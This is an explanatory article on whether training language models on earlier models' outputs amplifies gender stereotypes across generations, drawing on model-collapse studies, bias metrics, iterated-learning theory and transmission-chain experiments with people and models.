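# Whether training language models on model outputs amplifies social stereotypes across generations

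## How a stereotype could pass from one model to the next

Large language models learn from large collections of text, much of it from the web. Since chatbots came into wide use in late 2022, models have written some of the text on the web, and developers keep collecting web pages to train new models. Researchers therefore ask whether a social stereotype in one model's output can enter the training data of later models, and whether it becomes stronger as it passes from one model to the next.

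Suppose, for example, that a company uses a model to write staff biographies for hospital websites, and the model calls nearly every nurse "she". A crawler copies the pages, and a developer adds them to the training text of a new model. Male nurses now make up a slightly smaller share of the nurses in that text, so the new model could be more likely to call a nurse "she" when asked for a biography.

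Researchers have observed the separate steps of this loop. Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories*, asked four models from 2023 for 100-word stories and found that 98 to 100% of the nurses were "she", compared with 88% in US Census data. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, found a similar pattern in later models. They collected over 1.5 million worker profiles, each with a short biography, from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, and one gender dominated in most of the 41 occupations. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, extracted 397,340 biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Those biographies date from before chatbots, but the same filter would also pick up biographies written by a model.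 Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran the whole loop as an experiment by training a small model on the *Bias in Bios* biographies, generating new ones with it, and training again on the result.

A stereotype here is a generalised association between a social group and a trait or role, such as women with nursing. Synthetic text is text that a model produced. A generation is one round in which a model produces text and the next learner receives it. Recursive training means training each model partly or wholly on the output of an earlier one. Bias amplification occurs when a measured association or slant grows over generations beyond its level in the starting data or model. The stories about nurses do not yet show amplification by this definition, because Menz and colleagues compared a single generation with the workforce.

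A general shift towards one group can also look like a stereotype. The same four models wrote "she" for 36 to 80% of surgeons, compared with 18% in the census. They overrepresented women among both nurses and surgeons, which strengthens the usual stereotype for nurses and weakens it for surgeons. Van der Linden and colleagues separate a general shift from exaggerated stereotypes by regressing the models' shares of women on the real shares. The intercept captures a shift common to all occupations, and a slope above 1 means that the models exaggerate the differences between occupations.

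The direction in which model-written text shifts the next model's bias also depends on which version of a model writes the text. Developers first train a base model on web text and then post-train it on example answers, preference judgements and tasks with checkable solutions. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, found that the open base model OLMo 7B under-represented women in most occupations even more than its training corpus did. Two post-trained versions shifted towards women, but still placed comparatively few in traditionally male jobs. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed the newer OLMo 3 through three stages of post-training. The odds that it made a worker of unspecified gender female rose to 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times those of the base model. The data for the first stage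 held only 7.7% more female than male words, too little to explain the change. An experiment that repeatedly trains a base model on its own output is therefore a poor guide to the direction in which chatbot text would shift bias.

### Four possible outcomes

When each model is trained on the previous model's outputs, a stereotype can persist, grow and then level off, grow faster each round, or fade. The table uses invented figures for a gap between women and men, in percentage points.

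| Outcome | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persists | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Grows to a plateau | 10 | 14 | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Accelerates | 10 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 25 |
| Fades | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

A single before-and-after comparison cannot show whether amplification is levelling off or speeding up. Telling these apart takes several rounds of training, with changes between rounds that are larger than the measurement noise. Percentages also cannot exceed 100, so a model that already writes "she" for 98% of nurses can rise by at most two points.

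Whether bias grows can also depend on how much there is at the start. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, fed the output of the small model Gemma-2-2b-it back to it as prompts for three rounds, without retraining it. On one of their measures, bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109 when the first prompts had little bias and fell from 0.273 to 0.203 when they had a lot. They interpret this as movement towards the model's own level of bias. The two series had not met after three rounds, so the common level is an extrapolation. However, an experiment with only one of these starting points would have shown only growth or only decline.

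### What carries over between generations

Experiments on recursive training differ in which weights (the numbers that training adjusts) each generation starts from. With a restart, every generation begins from the same starting model, and only the data carry over. With continued training, each generation begins from the previous generation's weights, so both data and weights carry over. If a stereotype grows under restart, it must have passed through the text. Under continued training, the growth may come partly from the extra training itself, so the experiment needs a control trained for the same number of rounds on human text. Proskurina and colleagues ran such a control alongside both versions, which they call "iterative" (restart) and "recursive" (continued training). Over the control's five rounds on human biographies, their main measure of bias stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 points.

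The other choice concerns the data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, write the source of the next training set as a mixture:

next data = α × new model's output + β × previous round's data + γ × original data

The three shares add up to 1. Replacement means training only on new synthetic text, so α = 1. Preservation adds a fixed share of human text each round, so γ is greater than zero. Accumulation keeps all earlier data and adds each new batch. If the batches are equal in size, human text makes up 1/2 of the data after one round and 1/6 after five, but the amount of human text never shrinks. The choice has large effects on quality. In the experiments in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), replacement led towards collapse and accumulation avoided it.

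Data described by these labels can still include some human text. In one version of their experiment, Proskurina and colleagues use replacement, discarding the old data every round, but each "synthetic" biography opens with 30 tokens (words or parts of words) from a human one. On average, the model wrote only about 52% of the text. These openings tie every generation to the original data and probably slow any drift.

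Some experiments pass text repeatedly through a fixed model without training. As *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, any change in the text then comes from how the model transforms its input, since its weights stay the same. These experiments can show the direction in which a model changes a text, but not how much of that change a newly trained model would learn.

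### Model collapse and the loss of rare content

In the best-known experiment on recursive training, Shumailov and colleagues studied variety and quality but did not measure stereotypes. They define model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data. In early collapse, the model loses the tails of the distribution, meaning rare content. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies far less.

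Their language experiment is now old, and it was small even when it appeared. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia text. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next generation on the continuations. Every generation started from the same base model. When they kept no original data, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) rose from 20 to 28 on real Wikipedia text. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the damage was minor. By the ninth generation, the model responded to one prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

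Part of the loss may come from beam search, which Shumailov's team used to generate text. Beam search looks for the most likely continuation, so it trims unusual wording before any retraining. In *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea*, Shumailov told Science News that collapse was unlikely to affect ordinary users because large companies check their data for drift.

Repeated training can eliminate rare content without strengthening an association on average, as the simplest mathematical case in the paper by Shumailov and colleagues shows. In this case, the learner copies the proportions in its sample perfectly, and each round uses a new sample of fixed size. Suppose nurses are "she" in 88% of biographies at the start. One sample of a hundred may contain 91 women and another 85, and the next generation copies whichever proportion it gets. Eventually, chance permanently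 eliminates one of the pronouns. The probability that a pronoun survives equals its original share, so out of a hundred such loops, about 88 end with only female nurses and about 12 with only male ones. Every loop has lost its variety, but the average across loops is still 88% women.

Sampling accidents also remove rare cases slowly. For simple distributions, *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred at the start. The balanced training set of Proskurina and colleagues has about 990 biographies per occupation. If men make up 9% of the nurses there, as they do in the test data, the set includes about 90 male nurses, and sampling accidents alone would take far more than five rounds to remove them.

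A stereotype therefore grows steadily over a few rounds only if something biases each round in the same direction. A generation method that favours the most likely word does this. If it halved the share of male nurses each round, the share would fall from 12% to 6%, then 3%, then 1.5%. An association can also strengthen without anything disappearing. In a model's output, the share of teachers who are women could rise from 60% to 75% while male teachers remained common and the prose stayed just as good. Strengthening a stereotype and losing rare cases coincide when the cases that contradict the stereotype are themselves rare. Shumailov and colleagues note that low-probability events often concern marginalised groups, and that a model has to retain them to make fair predictions.

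### How researchers measure a stereotype

Counting associations is the most direct method. Thaler and colleagues took up to 100,000 documents from Dolma, the corpus used to train OLMo, for each of 220 occupations and counted the sentences in which the occupation appeared with gendered words such as "she" or "him". Homemaker had the strongest link to women, at 84.8%, and only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female. The same count can be applied to a model's output to compare it with the training data.

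Other tests compare the probabilities that a model assigns to sentences. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. In one pair, the first sentence calls a discovery surprising for a female astrophysicist and the second calls it surprising for a male one. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability, computed over the words that both sentences share. A model without the stereotypes would score 50%; the three models in the original study scored between 60.5% and 67.0%. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) points out that the sentences are short, lack context and reflect American stereotypes.

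A likelihood gap applies the same idea to whole texts. Proskurina and colleagues calculate the average improbability a model assigns to women's biographies in an occupation and subtract the average for men's. After training on human text, the gap for nurses was +0.079, so women's biographies were slightly harder to predict than men's, although most nurses in the data are women. The gap evidently measures something other than which gender a model predicts for a job.

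The equal-opportunity gap comes from classification. It is the difference between groups in how often a classifier recognises a true label. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained classifiers to infer a person's occupation from the rest of the biography. One of them recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, and their share among the surgeons it recognised follows from these figures:

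(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 0.116

The share of women drops from 14.6% to 11.6% in one pass. De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated ten rounds in which only the people recognised in one round entered the next, and the imbalance grew over the rounds.

### Why the measures disagree

In one run by Proskurina and colleagues, with continued training and human-written openings, the equal-opportunity gap for nurses went from −8.75 to −42.75 points in five rounds. By the end, the model recognised male nurses far less often than female ones. The likelihood gap for nurses barely changed, from +0.079 to +0.083. The CrowS-Pairs gender score fell from 57.8% to 55.6%, which on its own would look like a small improvement.

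How the measures are built explains much of this. For the equal-opportunity gap, the model chooses between "nurse" and "physician", so a slight change in the two scores can change the answer for many borderline biographies at once. The likelihood gap averages over every word, including universities and cities that have little to do with gender. CrowS-Pairs uses different sentences, and a two-point change on its gender section is a handful of pairs. The dramatic figure is also weak evidence of a trend, because it comes from a single occupation in a single round. In the restart version of the same experiment, the nurse gap was −27, −15, −8, −49 and −12 points in successive rounds.

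Kattamuri and colleagues also found that two measures moved in opposite directions on the same texts. From a medium starting level, the share of pronoun and occupation pairings that were stereotyped rose from 0.467 to 0.579, while a measure based on embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) fell from 0.180 to 0.134.

Older work on bias measurement gives reason to expect this. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 models and found that measures taken inside a model do not necessarily correlate with measures of its behaviour on tasks. Agreement depends on the task and the test data. When both kinds of measure targeted the same bias, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reported moderate to high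 correlations for working out whom a pronoun refers to, and almost none for detecting hate speech. On the Bias in Bios task, *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a strong correlation when both measures used the same dataset and practically none (r² = 0.025) when they used different ones. A fall in a model's CrowS-Pairs score is therefore not evidence that it has become fairer to male nurses, and a wider equal-opportunity gap does not show that it writes "she" more often.

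## What mathematical models of repeated learning predict

The mathematics of repeated learning comes from the study of human language. Some linguists proposed that languages share so many features because each generation learns from the speech of the one before. The theory of iterated learning describes what happens when every learner learns from the output of a learner who learned the same way. It applies to language models to the extent that they resemble the learners in the theory.

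Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out the consequences for learners who follow Bayes' rule. Such a learner has a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before the learner sees the data at hand. After seeing data, it combines the prior with how well each hypothesis explains them:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis (for example, that women make up 90% of the nurses in biographies), d is the data (for example, 40 biographies), and the result is the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish treat the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis, so it need not be a belief. That amount can depend on earlier data, limited memory or the learning algorithm itself.

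The learner must then settle on a hypothesis and produce data for the next learner. If it samples, choosing each hypothesis with its posterior probability, the chain converges to the prior. To see why, suppose that the learners in one round already hold each hypothesis with its prior probability. In the next round, the probability of holding hypothesis h, added up over all the data that a learner might receive, is

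Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = P(h)

so nothing changes. From any other starting point, the prior acts again in every round, while the original data entered only once. The distance to the prior shrinks geometrically. The amount of data in each round affects the speed but not the end point. There is an exception: if the data from one hypothesis can never suggest another, the first learner's hypothesis persists forever. Kalish (2007) reports an experiment in which chains of people converged to the learners' biases as predicted.

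The outcome changes if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages that agree about some objects and differ about others. Suppose the languages agree about half of all objects, speakers make errors 5% of the time, each learner hears one utterance, and the prior probability of language A is 60%. An utterance about an object on which the languages agree gives no information about which language is in use, so a sampling learner picks A 60% of the time and a maximising learner always picks it. In the long run, 60% of sampling learners use A, compared with about 95% of maximising learners. The result for maximising learners would be the same with any prior for A between 50% and 95%.

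According to *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) concluded from this kind of result that cultural transmission often amplifies weak learning biases, and that the strength of a bias may be unrelated to the strength of its effect on the language. For stereotypes, this would mean that a slight slant in one model could become a large one after many rounds. This amplification depends on learners maximising, however, since chains of sampling learners only reproduce the prior.

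### Three mechanisms applied to the share of female nurses

The share of nurses described as women can change from one generation to the next because of a prior, the way a model generates text, or chance. Each example below involves only one of these mechanisms, and each generation trains only on the previous generation's output.

**Pull to a prior.** Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, model a learner who estimates how often each of two variants occurs. They describe the prior with a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a proportion. For a Beta(a, b) prior, the average of the learner's posterior is

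estimated share = (women seen + a) / (texts seen + a + b)

A Beta(9, 1) prior, which has an average of 0.90, acts as though the learner had already seen nine female nurses and one male. If 80% of the nurses in 40 new texts are women, the estimate is (32 + 9) / 50 = 0.82. If 97% are women, the expected estimate falls to 0.956. The gap to 0.90 shrinks by a fifth each round, so change is fastest at the start and the share levels off. Kattamuri and colleagues saw movement of this shape with Gemma, up from a low start and down from a high one.

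More text per round weakens the pull of the prior. Given the same prior, the gap halves in about three rounds with 40 texts per round and in about 280 rounds with 4,000. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) proves a related result, that learners eventually receive no new information if every round has the same amount of data, but that a slight, steady increase in the amount prevents this.

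The end point again depends on how the learner uses its posterior. The Beta(9, 1) distribution has an average of 0.90 but peaks at 1. A learner that picks the most probable share will estimate it as (women seen + 8) / 48. A share of 80% rises to 83%, and a share of 97% rises to 97.5%, until eventually the learner describes every nurse as a woman.

A prior can also favour the dominance of one gender without favouring either in particular. Reali and Griffiths show that when both parameters of the Beta distribution are equal and well below 1, learners expect one variant to dominate but have no preference about which. Chains that start from an even split then drift towards one extreme or the other, so each develops a strong association even though the average across chains remains 50%.

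**Sharpening.** Language models generate text by drawing each word from a probability distribution, and the temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely words. When there are two options, a temperature of 0.8 multiplies the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities) by 1/0.8 = 1.25. Suppose each new model copies the resulting proportions exactly and generates text at the same temperature. An option that starts with a 60% share rises to 62.4% after one round, about 78% after five and 98% after ten. The increase per round grows from 2.4 percentage points in the first round to 4.9 in the sixth and seventh, then shrinks as the share approaches 100%.

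Sharpening strengthens whichever option is already in the majority, whether or not it matches a stereotype. Menz and colleagues tested four chatbots, which depicted between 36% and 80% of surgeons as women. One round of training on outputs sampled at temperature 0.8 would move the lowest figure to 33% and the highest to 85%, so two developers' models could drift in opposite directions. A share of 50% would not move. Temperature acts on each word rather than on a whole biography, so the true effect on a share could be larger or smaller than the 1.25 used here.

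**Chance drift.** As in the earlier example of perfect copying, random sampling eventually eliminates one gender from each loop, but the average share of each gender across loops stays the same because drift has no preferred direction. If men start as 10% of the nurses, they disappear in nine loops out of ten. With a fresh sample of 50 texts each round, a standard approximation from population genetics puts the average time until one gender disappears at about 33 rounds.

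The same model can describe both drift and the pull toward a prior. Reali and Griffiths show that variants passed on by learners who use the formula above behave like genes in the Wright–Fisher model, in which variants spread by chance and mutation occasionally reintroduces lost ones. The prior has the same effect as mutation. After seeing 40 female nurses and no male ones, a learner with the Beta(9, 1) prior still estimates the share of women at 98%, so male nurses can reappear. If the prior has no weight, only drift remains and lost variants cannot return.

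The table gives the expected percentage of women among nurses. For drift, it also gives the standard deviation across many loops, in percentage points.

| Mechanism | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull to a prior, low start | 80 | 82.0 | 83.6 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 90 |
| Pull to a prior, high start | 97 | 95.6 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 90.8 | 90 |
| Sharpening | 60 | 62.4 | 65.3 | 77.5 | 97.8 | 100 |
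| Drift, average | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 or 100 in each loop |
| Drift, spread across loops | 0 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 9.3 | 12.8 | 30 |

### Telling the mechanisms apart

A single rising series could come from any of the three mechanisms. An acceleration followed by a plateau looks like sharpening, but *Words as alleles* shows that chance drift can also produce the S-shaped curves seen in the history of languages. Researchers therefore need to vary the conditions to tell the mechanisms apart.

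One option is to vary the starting point. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, start chains from texts with many different values of a property and fit a line:

final value = I + s × initial value

In the pull example, s is 0.33 after five rounds, and a value that started at 90% would also end at 90%. Under drift, s is 1 on average. Under sharpening, the relationship is curved. Its slope near 50% is about 3 after five rounds, which means that small initial differences there have roughly tripled.

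Another option is to vary the number of texts and repeat each run. Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) define drift as unbiased sampling error, which is stronger in smaller samples. Using four times as many texts halves the random variation in each round. Drift should therefore change the shares for rare occupations more than for common ones, and repeated runs should move in different directions. Repetition matters even when a real pull exists, because the first step in the pull example is only two points, while the share in a sample of 40 texts varies by about six points through chance alone.

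Sharpening stops at a sampling temperature of 1 and reverses above it, so changing the temperature isolates its effect. Unlike drift and the pull to a prior, sharpening does not weaken when each round contains more text. It could therefore matter more than either in a loop with millions of documents per round, unless the prior is very strong. Including a fixed share of human text in each round would counteract sharpening by pulling the model's output towards the figure in human text.

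The mechanisms can also act together. If learners with the Beta(9, 1) prior generate text at a temperature of 0.8, the expected share settles near 97% rather than 90%, ignoring sampling noise. The level at which bias plateaus is therefore not necessarily the level a model would have without the loop.

### The theory applied to language models

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, applied the theory to language models and argued that repeated learning amplifies the biases in the models' priors. In each round of their version, a model learns from its predecessor's data (imitation), performs a task while feedback eliminates unsuitable hypotheses (interaction), and generates data for the next model (transmission).

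Their main theorem assumes that all the models share a prior, update by Bayes' rule, choose the most probable hypothesis and pass on enough samples. It also treats the interaction phase as a perfect filter. Under these assumptions, the models eventually place nearly all their probability on one hypothesis, which is a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that pass the filter. In each round, a model chooses the h that maximises

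average of log P(d | h) + (1/m) × log P(h)

where m is the number of texts and the average runs over texts that the previous hypothesis would produce. The first term favours agreement with the predecessor, and the second favours the prior. The proof matches these rounds to the expectation-maximisation algorithm, a statistical procedure that never lowers the quantity it is maximising, which here is the prior probability of the current hypothesis. Ren and colleagues note that a very large m slows the process because the prior then has little influence on each choice.

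The theorem's prediction for stereotypes depends on what counts as a hypothesis. If the most probable hypothesis is that 90% of nurses are women, the share settles at 90%, even though the model now assigns that hypothesis a probability of 1. The share reaches 100% only if the most probable hypothesis is that all nurses are women. The theorem therefore predicts growing certainty about a pattern, and the measured stereotype can still end up weaker than in the starting data.

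The assumption that models maximise is also questionable. Ren and colleagues argue that a model given many examples in its prompt behaves as though it had picked the single best hypothesis, because the others have almost no probability left. However, Griffiths and Kalish showed that a learner who averages over all hypotheses when producing data behaves like a sampling learner. The small remaining probabilities let a chain of learners move between hypotheses and match the prior in the long run. An exact Bayesian predictor generating text at a temperature of 1 would therefore not exaggerate its prior.

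#### What the experiments found

Ren and colleagues first simulated ideal Bayesian learners who named four objects, with a prior that favoured short rules. Without an interaction phase, the learners ended up using one name for all four objects. The interaction phase, in which they had to identify objects from each other's names, acted as a filter. It changed how quickly they settled on names and led them to a systematic naming scheme instead.

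They then tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral-8x7B on a reasoning puzzle, without retraining them. The researchers showed a model which combinations of objects switched on a light, and the model wrote a rule for each object and generated new examples from those rules. A fresh copy then inferred rules from those examples. To implant a bias, the researchers renamed one object "screen" and told the model to turn off the screen after the experiment. This instruction, which had nothing to do with the puzzle, made the model more likely to give the screen the value "off" in its rules.

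Over the rounds, the models became almost certain of a single rule, faster at lower temperatures. When the original examples gave weak evidence, the probability of "off" rose to nearly 1 for five of the six bias strengths tested. Stronger evidence slowed the rise. These results show that an irrelevant preference can come to dominate a chain, but growing certainty about one rule does not by itself show that the models maximise. Sampling learners with plenty of data would also be certain in each round, so telling the two kinds of learner apart would require the distribution of final rules over many chains.

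In a further test, a biased rule and an unbiased rule both fitted all eight original examples. The researchers added an external program that checked each proposed rule against those examples. For one version of GPT-3.5, the check raised the number of examples that the final rule predicted correctly from 4.8 to 7.7. Yet the proportion of final rules that were biased also rose, from 70% to 80%. It rose for a newer GPT-3.5 and for Mixtral too, and stayed at 90% for Claude. The researchers counted this as a success because they had made the biased rule the intended answer. The result also suggests that filtering for accuracy would do little against stereotypes, because a biography of a female nurse can fit a stereotype without containing an error.

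The next experiment had a model write acronyms, using its own previous batch of 20 as examples. Models tend to favour common words, so the researchers counted how many of the acronyms were common words. When the share was 20 to 50% in the first batch, it rose to between 93 and 98% in the last, and when it started at 10%, it rose to 44%. Allowing only uncommon words as examples reduced the final share to between 22 and 50%, but in four of the five conditions it still matched or exceeded the starting share.

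Only one experiment, by Ren and colleagues, updated the model's weights. It repeatedly trained Llama 2 7B on its own answers, which another model ranked by helpfulness. The answers grew longer with training and became much longer than those of a version trained without this loop. Instructing the ranking model to rank concise answers higher limited the growth, but a stronger version of that instruction made the answers less helpful. The growth may not come from Llama's prior, since the ranking model itself could have ranked long answers higher. None of the experiments measured a social stereotype.

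The theory also assumes that all generations have the same prior, but the web contains text from many developers' models. Ren and colleagues alternated different models in some chains and still found amplification. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reports that stronger biases won in earlier simulations of chains with mixed learners, although the link between individual biases and the final outcome is indirect. A model with a pronounced stereotype could therefore have more influence than its share of the text suggests.

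### How far neural networks behave like Bayesian learners

A neural network can be a maximising learner and still reproduce the proportions in its data. Networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts their weights in small steps to reduce errors. Griffiths and Kalish note that researchers can interpret this as a search for the most probable hypothesis. The hypothesis here is a whole set of weights, and one set of weights can represent a split of 90% to 10%. Whether a network exaggerates the majority would then depend on imperfect training and on how it generates text.

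Experiments with networks show biases growing over generations. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021) with 300 generations of ten small networks each. Individual networks learned some kinds of quantifier (words such as "most") slightly more easily than others, and over the generations the more easily learned kinds emerged from random starting points. The networks had no earlier training, so the bias came from how they learn.

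Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran a larger test with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In each of ten rounds, they had a model write 50,000 passages and fine-tuned the original base model on them. They repeated each condition five times and measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. With ordinary starting text, this score rose to 0.47 by the third round and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. With artificially regular starting text, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. The two series ended close together, as the theory predicts for learners with the same prior. Stopping after three rounds would have suggested the wrong long-term direction, so a short experiment on stereotypes could also mislead. Guo and colleagues describe the link to Bayesian learning as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

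It is also unclear whether every network has a single prior. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) studied BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. BERT's predictions for different positions in a sentence may not be consistent with a single probability distribution, so the result of a chain can depend on the order in which it replaces words. Choosing the positions at random solves this problem, and the resulting sentences had word frequencies close to those of BERT's training text. Models that write from left to right, as chatbots do, define a single distribution. Even so, Perez and colleagues avoid assuming that language models have priors as people do, and measure only where the text ends up.

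The most important difference between the theory and practice is where each generation begins. Restarting each generation from the same model comes closest to the theory, because everything the starting model has learned, including its stereotypes, acts as a fixed prior. If each generation instead continues training the previous model, the prior moves, and the theorems no longer guarantee a return to a fixed level. A new model trained from random weights starts with no association between women and nursing, so any pull towards that stereotype has to come from the data or from later post-training.

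## Transmission chains with people and with language models

A transmission chain is an experiment in which each participant reproduces what the previous one passed on, as in the game of telephone. Psychologists have long used these chains to study how stereotypes survive retelling. Since 2023, researchers have run similar experiments with copies of a language model in place of people, without retraining the model.

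Frederic Bartlett introduced transmission chains to psychology in 1932. Each person in a chain reproduced a story or drawing from memory, and the next person received that version. Martin, Cunningham and colleagues (2017) summarise his findings in *How societal stereotypes might form and evolve via cumulative cultural evolution*. People tended to forget details that clashed with the context or their expectations, and they mistakenly added details that fitted. The material became simpler, more logical and easier to remember, so people later in the chain could pass it on more accurately.

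### Retelling stories that contain stereotypes

Kashima (2000), in *Maintaining cultural stereotypes in the serial reproduction of narratives*, applied the method to gender stereotypes. Chains of five people retold a story about a married couple in which some details matched the stereotypes and others contradicted them. For example, the husband invites his boss to a dinner party in the hope of a promotion, and the wife cooks for it, but she goes out for drinks with friends before the dinner.

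Earlier research on individual memory often found that people recall details that contradict a stereotype better than those that match it. Kashima's chains showed this too near the start, but the matching details survived better over the chain as a whole. Researchers who tested only one person per story could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about which details survive repeated retelling.

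One explanation is that people choose details to suit their listeners. Lyons and Kashima (2001) argued in *The reproduction of culture* that people favour details that fit a stereotype when they communicate, which makes a story more stereotypical as it is retold. In 2003 they reported further experiments in which four-person chains retold a story about a member of a stereotyped group. Details relevant to the stereotype became more consistent with it along the chain, while unrelated details faded. According to the review by Martin and colleagues, social pressure seems to drive this bias more than memory limits do, because tellers consider whether their audience is likely to endorse the stereotype. In *Maintaining stereotypes in communication*, Lyons and Kashima (2006) examined the role of memory with 20 four-person chains, and the results also pointed to the intention to communicate.

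The pattern also appears in face-to-face conversation. *Transmitting stereotype-relevant information in conversation* describes two studies with Chinese undergraduates, each with ten chains of four people. The chains in one study passed on a research report about Tchambuli men, and those in the other passed on a story about a football player. In both studies, people passed on more stereotype-consistent details than inconsistent ones.

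If the bias depends on an audience, it may not carry over to language models, because they do not write for people they know. Training on human preference judgements could have a similar effect by rewarding text that readers find familiar, but none of the model experiments described below tests this.

### Learning about groups without communicating

*The spontaneous formation of stereotypes via cumulative cultural evolution* (Martin, Hutchison and colleagues, 2014) removed communication and started with no stereotype. The study used drawings of 27 aliens, one for each combination of three colours, three shapes and three ways of moving. Each alien received six random traits from a list of 48, such as "tidy" or "arrogant".

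The first participant in a chain studied 13 of the aliens, each shown three times for 15 seconds. The participant then chose six traits for each of the 27 aliens, including the 14 they had not seen. The next person studied the participant's answers for 13 randomly selected aliens. The researchers ran 24 chains of seven people and did not tell participants that their answers would be passed on to anyone else.

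Participants matched the previous set of traits 15% of the time in the first round and 46% by the seventh. The material had become easier to learn because participants used fewer different traits (22 on average, down from 39) and aliens that looked alike had come to share traits. In one chain, blue aliens ended up mostly sensible and successful, while green ones were vulgar. From the second round on, participants did better than chance even on aliens they had not studied, because they could infer the traits from the group.

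These stereotypes did not come from the original descriptions. Only 13% of the original traits were still in place at the end, against 12.4% expected by chance. Yet in all 24 chains, aliens with two visible features in common shared more traits than expected by chance. The participants evidently shared a tendency to sort aliens into types, but had no reason to link a particular colour to a particular trait. Reali and Griffiths's model allows something similar, because a prior can favour a strong association without favouring either direction.

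The match between appearance and traits typically stopped growing around the fourth round, well below the maximum possible. Participants still treated some aliens as individuals, and once simple stereotypes had formed, they changed less as they passed from person to person.

### Gender stereotypes from a balanced start

Dallimore, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Many mickles make a muckle*, adapted this method to stereotypes that the participants already knew. They assigned traits to photographs of eight women and eight men. Each face got two stereotypically feminine traits (such as "caring"), two stereotypically masculine ones (such as "arrogant") and two neutral ones (such as "secretive"). As groups, the women and men started with identical traits. Each participant studied all 16 profiles and then chose six traits for every face from a list of 48. Their answers became the next participant's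 study material, for four rounds.

The first three experiments had 16 chains each and differed only in the supposed workplace: teams without a job title, with feminine-sounding names such as "community outreach", or with masculine-sounding names such as "mobility analysts". The fourth experiment used the masculine team names in 64 chains and compared mixed-sex groups with single-sex groups. The table gives the percentage of chosen traits that matched or contradicted the stereotype for the person's sex. Each figure would be about 33% if traits were chosen at random.

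| Setting | Matching, round 1 | Matching, round 4 | Contradicting, round 1 | Contradicting, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No job title | 31 | 39 | 36 | 36 |
| Feminine team names | 36 | 41 | 34 | 29 |
| Masculine team names | 36 | 44 | 32 | 27 |
| Masculine names, both sexes (repeat) | 35 | 41 | 33 | 28 |
| Masculine names, one sex only | 33 | 36 | 34 | 37 |

Gender stereotypes re-emerged in three of the five settings. When no job title was given, traits that matched the stereotypes became more common, but by the end they were not significantly more common than traits that contradicted them. No stereotype emerged when all the faces were of one sex, so the contrast between women and men seems to matter.

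The effect came largely from errors. When participants misremembered a trait in the first round, they were as likely to choose one that matched the stereotype as one that contradicted it. By the fourth round, 26% of all choices were errors that matched the stereotype and 18% were errors that contradicted it.

Dallimore and colleagues also found signs that the growth was speeding up. Across the first three experiments, participants in round 1 raised the share of matching traits by 0.7 percentage points over what they had studied, and participants in round 4 raised it by 4.5. The researchers suggest that a partly stereotyped environment strengthens people's tendency to remember in stereotyped ways. In the simple model of the share of female nurses, where the prior is fixed, change is fastest at the start and then slows.

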